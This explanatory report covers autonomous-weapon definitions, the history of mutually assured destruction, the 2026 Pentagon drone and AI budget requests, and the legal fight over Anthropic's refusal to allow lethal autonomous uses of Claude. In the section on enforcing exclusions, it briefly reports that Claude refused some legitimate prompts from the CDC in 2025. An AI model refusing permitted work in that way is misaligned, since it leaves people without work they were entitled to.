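# Military pressure on AI development, and whether mutually assured destruction limits the risk from autonomous weapons

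## What are autonomous weapons, and what is mutually assured destruction?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Several armed forces are developing such weapons and building artificial intelligence (AI) into the software that finds targets and advises commanders. Mutually assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each of two states can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Many people credit it with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly during the Cold War. People disagree about whether fear of such destruction will also limit wars between automated forces, partly because both terms cover more than one thing.

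### Degrees of autonomy

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that states have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Many writers use the Pentagon's. Its current text, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), describes a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. This definition depends on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets much more than on the weapon's technical sophistication. An advanced drone that flies itself across a continent but waits for a person to pick the target does not meet the definition, while a crude gun that automatically fires at anything warm does.

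The definition also covers weapons that a supervisor can override, as long as they can attack without further input. Writers on the subject usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack, while a human on the loop supervises and can stop an attack that proceeds by itself. Just Security's article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" categories. A weapon with a human on the loop therefore counts as autonomous, which is easy to miss when an official promises that people will supervise it.

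Existing weapons vary in how autonomous they are. Remotely piloted drones, such as the American Reaper, are at the low end. An autopilot may hold the drone's course, but a crew on the ground watches the camera picture, picks the target and releases the weapon. The crew depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam or hijack, and even a good link delays the drone's response to commands. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, regard that delay as the more important drawback, because a weapon that doesn't need the link reacts faster.

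Some drones have slightly more autonomy and home in on a target the operator chose. The operator marks a vehicle on a screen, and software tracks its image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails in the last seconds. This is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. If the vehicle disappears behind trees and the software is then allowed to go after a different one, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense made the same distinction in 2012, when it required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not attack targets of their own choosing after losing contact with their operators.

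Loitering munitions are flying warheads that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Only some are autonomous. Some send video to an operator, who chooses the target. Others carry a sensor tuned to one kind of object and attack whatever matches. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, which searches for radar transmissions. People still decide the area, time and kind of target for a Harpy attack, but they do not pick the individual radar, so the Harpy is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

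Automatic missile defences have selected their own targets for decades. They detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles or mortar shells, and their crews can set them to fire without approval because there may be no time for a person to react. Altmann and Sauer prefer to call them "automatic". Such systems stand still or ride on ships and trailers, repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits, and fire at objects. Altmann and Sauer worry about weapons that would operate for long periods in open and changing surroundings, against targets that include people. They admit that the distinction has a wide grey area. Some defensive systems can also fire back at the source of incoming shells, where there are likely to be soldiers. By the plain wording of the definition, a missile defence is an autonomous weapon whenever its crew lets it fire by itself. The distinction between automatic and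 autonomous is best read as describing how predictable the weapon is.

A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and coordinate their movements. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones, which could make collective decisions and adapt their formation, but these abilities do not include selecting targets. A swarm becomes an autonomous weapon when its drones are armed and their software is allowed to use the weapons without approval. A commander could in principle approve each strike, but with a hundred drones in the air, one person probably could not give each strike much thought.

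A weapon may move along this scale without any new hardware. Altmann and Sauer stress that autonomy depends largely on software, and that someone could convert a remotely controlled combat drone to fire by itself. Two drones with the same hardware can therefore belong at different points on the scale, and an outside observer may not be able to tell them apart.

Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons in that they are software that proposes targets or actions to a person, who decides. Examples include a program that sifts drone footage for likely missile launchers and an early-warning network that reports an attack to a duty officer. Neither is a weapon, and an artillery battery that fires on a machine-made target list after an officer approves it is not an autonomous weapon either. This distinction holds only as long as the officer really decides. *Artificial Intelligence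 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI in nuclear forces, describes automation bias, in which people who think too highly of a technology stop looking for its errors. An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds has a formal role in the decision but contributes very little to it.

### Second strikes and assured destruction

If one nuclear state could destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, its leaders would have a reason to attack in a crisis. The other state's leaders, knowing this, would have a reason to fire before they lost their weapons. These incentives change when a state has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that would survive a first strike and could retaliate with unacceptable damage. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, attributes the great powers' second-strike capability to the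 size, mobility, hardening against blast and relative concealment of their arsenals. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker has to find them before it can destroy them. When both sides have such forces, neither can prevent retaliation by striking first, and the result is mutually assured destruction (MAD).

The best-known standard for how much damage counts as unacceptable came out of a budget dispute. Robert McNamara, who became US defense secretary in 1961, at first favoured aiming at Soviet forces and sparing cities in the opening stages of a war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), the commanders of the American bombers and missiles responded by asking for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara kept asking his aide William Kaufmann what the upper limit should be. "Assured destruction" set that limit at enough weapons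 to absorb a surprise attack and then destroy a fixed share of the Soviet population and of Soviet industry.

The share of the Soviet population and industry to be destroyed changed over time. Payne (2023), in *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting*, quotes an early version in which McNamara asked for 30 percent of the population, 50 percent of industry and 150 cities, and one from 1964 with 25 percent of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. The lasting version was 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. The State Department's Office of the Historian summarises the calculations behind it in an *Editorial Note*. After a Soviet attack, 100 one-megaton American warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would raise the figures to 21 and 72 percent. The second hundred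 added only 6 percentage points of population and 13 of industry, and further warheads would add even less for their cost. Two hundred delivered warheads met both criteria, which gave McNamara a reason to stop buying more.

These numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. Kaufmann later called assured destruction "a white lie", meant mainly to fend off the Air Force. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. In a September 1967 speech, quoted in another Air & Space Forces Magazine article, McNamara said that 400 delivered weapons would destroy half of Soviet industry, although his analysts expected far fewer weapons to destroy more than that. And no calculation could establish how much damage Soviet leaders would find unacceptable. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) gives two opinions on this. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security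 adviser, held that any real political leader would see one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder. Harold Brown, later defense secretary, thought that Soviet leaders might accept heavy losses if the United States ceased to exist and their own country could recover. A small surviving force is enough to deter an attack on Bundy's view, while on Brown's, deterrence also depends on which country would be better off afterwards.

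Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute and a critic of the policy, added "mutual" to McNamara's phrase "assured destruction", observing that an all-out nuclear exchange would destroy both countries. He meant the resulting term, with its acronym MAD, as an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates it to 1969, though some accounts give 1962. Brennan objected to a permanent arrangement that would, by design, kill millions of innocent civilians if it ever failed, and he wrote that the United States should be "seeking ways out of it, not ways to enshrine it".

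### A condition first, a policy second

MAD is primarily a condition between states, although Brennan was attacking it as a policy. It holds when both sides have forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, whatever their governments say. In a 1970s debate summarised in the Congressional Record, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued that neither technology nor strategy could change the fact that each country held the other hostage.

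American policy moved away from assured destruction. In 1974 and again in 1980, the government adopted plans for more selective strikes, with greater weight on military targets. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "We never targeted cities." The Soviet Union could still retaliate, so the condition of mutually assured destruction remained. It did not depend on a shared doctrine, and Boylan and colleagues found little evidence that Soviet leaders had ever accepted the American theory.

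This condition does not always hold. A companion report, *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (1972), judged that in the late 1950s and early 1960s the United States could still have reached a position from which a first strike would reduce Soviet retaliation to a "tolerable" level. MAD could also end if a technology exposed hidden or mobile forces.

Forces alone do not deter an opponent. According to a 1976 study text for US Air Force officers, deterrence also requires the will to use them and an opponent who believes that the state has both. A state can therefore be in a condition of mutually assured destruction and still misjudge it.

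### Punishment, denial and stability

Assured destruction is the purest form of deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack by threatening retaliation. Deterrence by denial works by making an attack unlikely to succeed. If air defences that shoot down most incoming drones deter attacks, they do so by denial, because the attacker expects to waste the drones. Citing the scholar Robert Jervis, the political theorist Amadae links denial to the Cold War strategists, including Herman Kahn, who wanted usable nuclear options.

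Those strategists believed that an enemy would fear ending up worse off than the other side more than any absolute number of deaths. Some wanted weapons accurate enough to destroy Soviet forces, an approach known as counterforce, and others wanted defences. Brennan cited McNamara's own estimate that defences costing $10 billion to $20 billion could reduce American deaths in certain hypothetical wars in the 1970s from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Defenders of assured destruction answered that the Soviet Union would add missiles until it could overwhelm the defences. Critics of the more accurate weapons also worried that Soviet commanders who thought their missiles were vulnerable would feel pressure to launch them early in a crisis.

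That worry is about strategic stability, a condition in which no side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War is still possible under this condition, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that it should happen only if someone deliberately chooses it. Altmann and Sauer distinguish this crisis stability from arms-race stability, which is lost when one side's new weapons push the other to build more.

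Missiles with several warheads show how a weapon can upset both. If two states each have 100 missiles with one warhead apiece, an attacker uses at least one missile for every missile it destroys, so firing first brings no advantage in numbers. If each missile carries ten warheads, ten missiles can threaten all 100 on the other side, and the state that fires first may end up with far more missiles. Each missile that survives can do more damage in retaliation, yet the incentive to fire first has grown. Stability depends heavily on which weapons would survive an attack, and a more destructive arsenal can reduce it. This stability also applies only to the largest kind of war. Safety from such a war may make smaller attacks more tempting, an idea that strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

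### Three claims about deterrence and AI

People who expect mutual destruction to limit military AI may be making any of three arguments, called claims 1, 2 and 3 here. Each relies on a different threat, so evidence for one does not necessarily support another.

1. Nuclear MAD caps any war in which states use autonomous weapons. Governments will keep such a war limited, because each knows that unlimited escalation would end in its own destruction.

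2. Arsenals of autonomous weapons will deter each other as nuclear arsenals do. If two states can each inflict unacceptable damage with these weapons even after absorbing an attack, neither will start a war with them.

3. The threat of sabotage will restrain the development of the most powerful AI. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage each of them from making the attempt.

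## How much military money goes into autonomous weapons and AI?

The largest public figure for military spending on autonomous systems comes from an American budget request that Congress has not approved. The request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon unit that develops, tests and fields drones and other uncrewed systems in large numbers. According to The Cipher Brief, Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that DAWG's budget was going from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The new budget would be about 240 times the old one. The money would pay for defences, containers and training as well as weapons, and nearly all of it depended on a special bill that had stalled by early December.

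### What the $55 billion would buy

The exact request is $54.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) divides it into $53.6 billion of "mandatory" funding and $1.0 billion of "discretionary" funding, two categories that reach the Pentagon through different laws. For the larger part, which the Pentagon calls the Drone Dominance initiative, the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives a breakdown. (The Department of War is the Pentagon's secondary official name.)

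| Part of the $53.6 billion | Amount | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial demand signal | $16.9 billion | 31% | Uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land, on the sea and under it |
| Counter-unmanned systems | $14.4 billion | 27% | Interceptors and other defences against drones, with protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | 25% | Leased sites, container platforms and commercial transport to keep drones supplied under attack |
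| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% | Software, interfaces and testing that let many systems work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | 8% | Personnel, exercises, integration and upkeep |

Weapons that attack fall mainly under the first line, so they account for at most about 31 percent of the money. The true share is probably lower, because that line covers uncrewed systems of all kinds, and some may carry cameras or cargo. The "demand signal" in its name refers to orders meant to persuade companies to expand their factories. The public document does not separate armed systems from unarmed ones, and the Pentagon keeps further details classified. Including the collaborative software, which would help armed drones attack together, raises the upper limit to about 40 percent.

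Many of the attack drones will not be autonomous weapons either, because an operator can steer a one-way attack drone (one that destroys itself on impact) all the way to its target. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian government adviser, reported in late 2026 that technology for flying drones with little or no human intervention still did not work as well as promised, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. Some of the defensive money, however, may buy weapons that do meet the definition, such as interceptor batteries that can fire without approval. The budget therefore gives no reliable figure for spending on autonomous weapons.

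Most of the $55 billion goes to logistics, defence, training and testing. That is only partly reassuring, because some of this spending supports the use of drones in war. The logistics line exists to sustain "autonomous operations under contested conditions", and a large drone force would be of little use in the Pacific, for instance, if nobody could store, move and replace the drones. The counter-drone line is the most reassuring part, because those defences would protect bases and infrastructure even if the United States bought no attack drones.

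Small drones are cheap, so the dollar share also understates how many weapons the money could buy. Executive Gov reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon launched a $1 billion program, also called Drone Dominance, to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. That is roughly $2,900 each. At that price, $16.9 billion would buy more than five million, although the real purchases would include larger and much more expensive craft. In the same budget request, the Pentagon asked for a similar amount, about $16.3 billion, for the Columbia class, the next generation of American nuclear missile submarines, including the purchase of one boat.

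The Pentagon describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment, and Puresource News, a minor outlet, reports that the group would have up to five years to commit it. Spread evenly over five years, the money would come to about $11 billion a year, still almost 50 times the group's fiscal 2026 budget.

### What Congress has approved

Congress provides discretionary funding through annual appropriations acts and mandatory funding through other laws. The Trump administration was counting on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, for the $350 billion mandatory part of its defence request. About 98 percent of DAWG's $54.6 billion request depended on that bill. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) listed the full $54.6 billion among the biggest losses if the bill failed, but $1 billion of it was in the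 discretionary request and didn't depend on the bill.

In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an Army conference that the Pentagon was requesting roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous and robotic systems. He expected "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and eventually millions. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treated this sum as separate from the $53.6 billion, but noted that the budget request did not make clear whether they were the same money. Primary Ignition's *Pentagon Drone Production Funding Push Reaches $50B in New Reconciliation* (2026) also described the two sums as separate.

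The two figures probably refer to the same money. The Department of War's overview, published in April, places the entire $53.6 billion inside the $350 billion reconciliation request, so Hegseth seems to have been repeating an existing request in round numbers. Primary Ignition itself cites a Federal News Network estimate of more than $55 billion for autonomy and robotics, including $1.2 billion that lawmakers had approved in an earlier reconciliation bill, whereas two separate requests would total more than $100 billion.

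Apart from that $1.2 billion and the $225 million for fiscal 2026, which may overlap, DAWG's money is mostly still in draft bills. The House has passed a defence authorization bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved its own version. Both would authorize the $1.0 billion in discretionary funding the Pentagon requested for the group. Authorization sets policy and spending limits but does not supply the money. The Senate committee's version would also restrict the group's funds and Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports to Congress.

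The appropriations bills, which would supply the money, provide only slightly more. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group and $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defences against small drones. The Senate committee's bill would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular appropriations. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, that bill includes an additional $3 billion for the group and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force. If the $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would receive about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted.

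In November neither bill had passed its full chamber, according to a Breaking Defense report carried on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page. The Pentagon was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called reconciliation "dead" and expected Congress to finish the budget in 2027, after Democrats took control of both chambers. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, ruled out a $350 billion bill and suggested one with around $100 billion for defence, as reported in Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'*. In early December President Trump still insisted that his total defence request "cannot be cut!", while Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* described reconciliation as apparently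 at a dead end.

Without that bill, the group will probably grow much more slowly than the request implied, but it may still take money from older weapons. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked how many "exquisite weapons and systems" the department would be willing to give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). He also conceded that without the bill the Pentagon would buy less and move more slowly. His remarks show how highly the Pentagon ranks these weapons, though Congress would have to approve any large transfer of money.

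### Computing for military AI

The Pentagon also asked for $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal", all of it through reconciliation. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reports that the money would pay for highly secure data centres, AI supercomputers and graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models. The Department of War's overview lists a larger item, $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which covers the same kinds of equipment plus regional computing centres near military commands and containerised computers for use in the field. The overview lists no other AI item large enough to include the AI Arsenal, so the $29.5 billion is probably already counted in the $46.0 billion.

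The same data centre could be used to schedule aircraft repairs or to search drone footage for targets, and the request does not break down computing by use. The Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects in 2023. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that they typically helped people gain insights and work more efficiently. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, told him that no AI in the department was "running around on its own". This evidence is three years old and leaves out classified work, but it is a reason not to count all military AI spending as spending on autonomous weapons.

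Funding for commanders' software has fared worse than funding for hardware. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, used up money from the operating accounts that pay for most of this software. The White House then asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, but no amount was specifically for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges its commercial interest. Still, the budget pressure he describes shows that a war can increase demand for military AI while using up the money to buy it.

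### Weak figures for other countries

No other major military power publishes a budget that allows a close comparison with the American request. For China, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a commonly cited estimate. It uses public procurement records from 2020 to estimate that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. The estimate misses secret contracts and is now six years out of date. It also covers signed contracts, while the $55 billion is a request that Congress has mostly not granted, so the ratio between them doesn't show how much more the United States spends.

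Russia classifies much of its military budget, so outsiders have little basis for estimating what it spends on autonomous weapons. Ukraine has been more open about its drone spending. In March 2025 its defence ministry planned to spend more than 110 billion hryvnias (about $2.6 billion) on some 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year. Pilots steer these drones using video from their onboard cameras, so most of that money was not for autonomous weapons. The figure excludes donated drones and those that military units bought themselves.

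European military spending is spread across national budgets that have no common category for autonomy. The European Defence Fund has about €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, but it supports joint research and development on every kind of military technology. Its rules bar funding for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over strikes on people. These figures confirm that other governments are paying for drones and military AI, but they don't show who is ahead or how much of any country's money goes to weapons that choose their own targets.

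### Does military money steer AI?

Military money once had much more influence over AI research. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now DARPA, was a principal funder of the early American AI laboratories, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In 1983 the agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on machine intelligence. Its intended products included a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The program fell short of its central goal, according to Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). By 2017, when the Pentagon started Project Maven to find objects in drone footage, it was using AI methods that universities and internet companies had developed. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap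 autonomous vehicles within about two years to keep pace with China. According to Puresource News, Replicator had stalled by 2025, and the Pentagon folded it into DAWG late that year.

Commercial investment is now far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The Pentagon's $46.0 billion request for AI infrastructure equals about 6 percent of that, and Congress had not approved it. The comparison is rough because the companies' total includes equipment for ordinary cloud services as well as AI, while the Pentagon's covers only part of its AI spending. Even so, no plausible correction would make the Pentagon the main funder of the most capable AI models.

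Officials and former officials describe the same imbalance. Gregory Allen, formerly a senior AI official at the Pentagon, told Bajak in 2023 that the department was struggling to adopt advances from the previous machine-learning breakthrough. Michael told senators in May 2026 that American laboratories would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years. He also said the United States needed to stay ahead in chips, power, innovation and capital to keep its six-to-12-month lead over China. These comments suggest that commercial AI now shapes military AI more than the other way round, at least for general-purpose models.

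Companies that make drones and military software are in a different position. Lackey writes that most investor-backed defence technology companies depend on government contracts to earn a return. As a group, they receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars, so a small change in the Pentagon's budget can determine which of them survive. The Pentagon's requirements also influence what they build. If it orders hundreds of thousands of attack drones and asks for software to coordinate them, companies have a strong reason to develop both. Automated targeting programs have few civilian customers whose needs could lead to a different design.

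So the claim that military money steers AI holds for these companies but is much weaker for the developers of general-purpose models. Even a small share of spending can matter, because the Pentagon can pay a contractor to adapt an existing model for planning attacks or choosing targets, which usually costs far less than training one from scratch. It can also attach conditions to its contracts with AI laboratories, and at least one laboratory, Anthropic, has refused them.

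## Can AI companies refuse lethal uses of their models?

An American AI company can refuse to sell its models for lethal uses, but it may not be able to do so and remain a military supplier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to do both. In early 2026 the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk, a term officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. A federal court in California struck down most of the government's measures, an appeals court in Washington upheld one of them, and the case was still open in late November. OpenAI, a rival, had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. So far, Anthropic's refusal has affected which companies supply the Pentagon more than it has limited what the Pentagon can obtain.

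### The agreement and its two exclusions

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, versions of the model for national security work, and in July its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

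Pentagon officials did not treat these exclusions as a danger at the time. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, a Pentagon security agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance while both exclusions were in force.

The weapons exclusion was also narrow. It covered only attacks made without a human decision, so under the terms Anthropic later offered, an officer could apparently use Claude to help plan a strike that a person then approved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had never objected to any particular military operation. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon also used Claude in the war with Iran.

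Anthropic had little power to enforce either exclusion. Once the Pentagon had a Claude model running on its classified systems, the company could not see what users asked, alter the model or switch it off. The usage policy was in effect a promise by the customer. A developer can also train a model to decline certain tasks, which doesn't depend on anyone's promise but may block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to unblock them. The difference between a contractual limit and a trained refusal later became important in court.

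### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so such a clause leaves the limits on them largely to Pentagon policy.

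Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, traded draft contract language by email for three months. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Or he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the exclusions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. Lin later noted that it was hard to reconcile treating Claude as a danger to national security with treating it as essential.

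Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to Lin's preliminary injunction ruling (2026), these orders meant that the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defence contractor.

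On 2 March, Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day, relying on two different laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract.

### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the two laws send challenges to different courts. Lin heard the San Francisco case, which also covered the orders by Trump and Hegseth. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the other.

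| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 2-1, on 25 September |

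On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked both orders and the designation she was reviewing, but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by lawful means. In her final ruling in August she read § 3252 as a law about covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor. Lin did not think that stubbornly insisting on contract terms made a supplier a potential saboteur.

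The government's evidence also weakened during the case. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut it. The government's lawyers argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version before delivering it, but they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

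The D.C. Circuit had seemed more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April, the judges declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war.

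In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. But Anthropic acknowledged that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more limits through training. Anthropic later said in a petition that the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a developer can manipulate a model simply by training it, so it did not matter that Anthropic lost access to Claude after delivery.

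Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, MLex, 2026).

The wording of the laws explains why one designation could fall while the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that both cases rested on the same basic facts, yet the D.C. Circuit majority attributed its designation to Anthropic's rejection of a contract term and found no link to the company's public advocacy. The timing supports the majority, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected the clause. But Hegseth's announcement attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology", which suggests retaliation. The contract dispute is enough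 to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. Lin's finding of retaliation is more convincing for the wider orders, because the dispute doesn't explain why the arts endowment had to stop as well.

The D.C. Circuit's reading could affect many companies besides Anthropic. All the major AI laboratories train their models to decline some requests. If such training is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could threaten any of them with exclusion during a negotiation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The majority would presumably answer that the Pentagon must still justify each designation. But in this case the Pentagon skipped the advance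 notice that the law normally requires, and the judges called the omission harmless.

For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for department work. Other agencies may use it, and Lin's injunction still blocks the wider orders. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the petition on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was little sign of a settlement, and Michael told CNBC that day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

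### The argument over who decides

Anthropic's main argument against autonomous weapons is that its models are not reliable enough. Large language models such as Claude sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. A mistake in choosing a target could kill the wrong people. Amodei told Michael in an email of 15 January that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations.

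That argument would weaken if the models became more reliable, but it was not the company's only reason. Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". It objects to mass surveillance because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Greater accuracy would not remove that objection, since it would make the surveillance more effective.

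The Pentagon's central argument is that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful use of force. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress makes the laws that bind them, but nobody elected Amodei. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could phone the company for permission when they needed an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Still, any commander would have good reason to object to such an arrangement during a battle.

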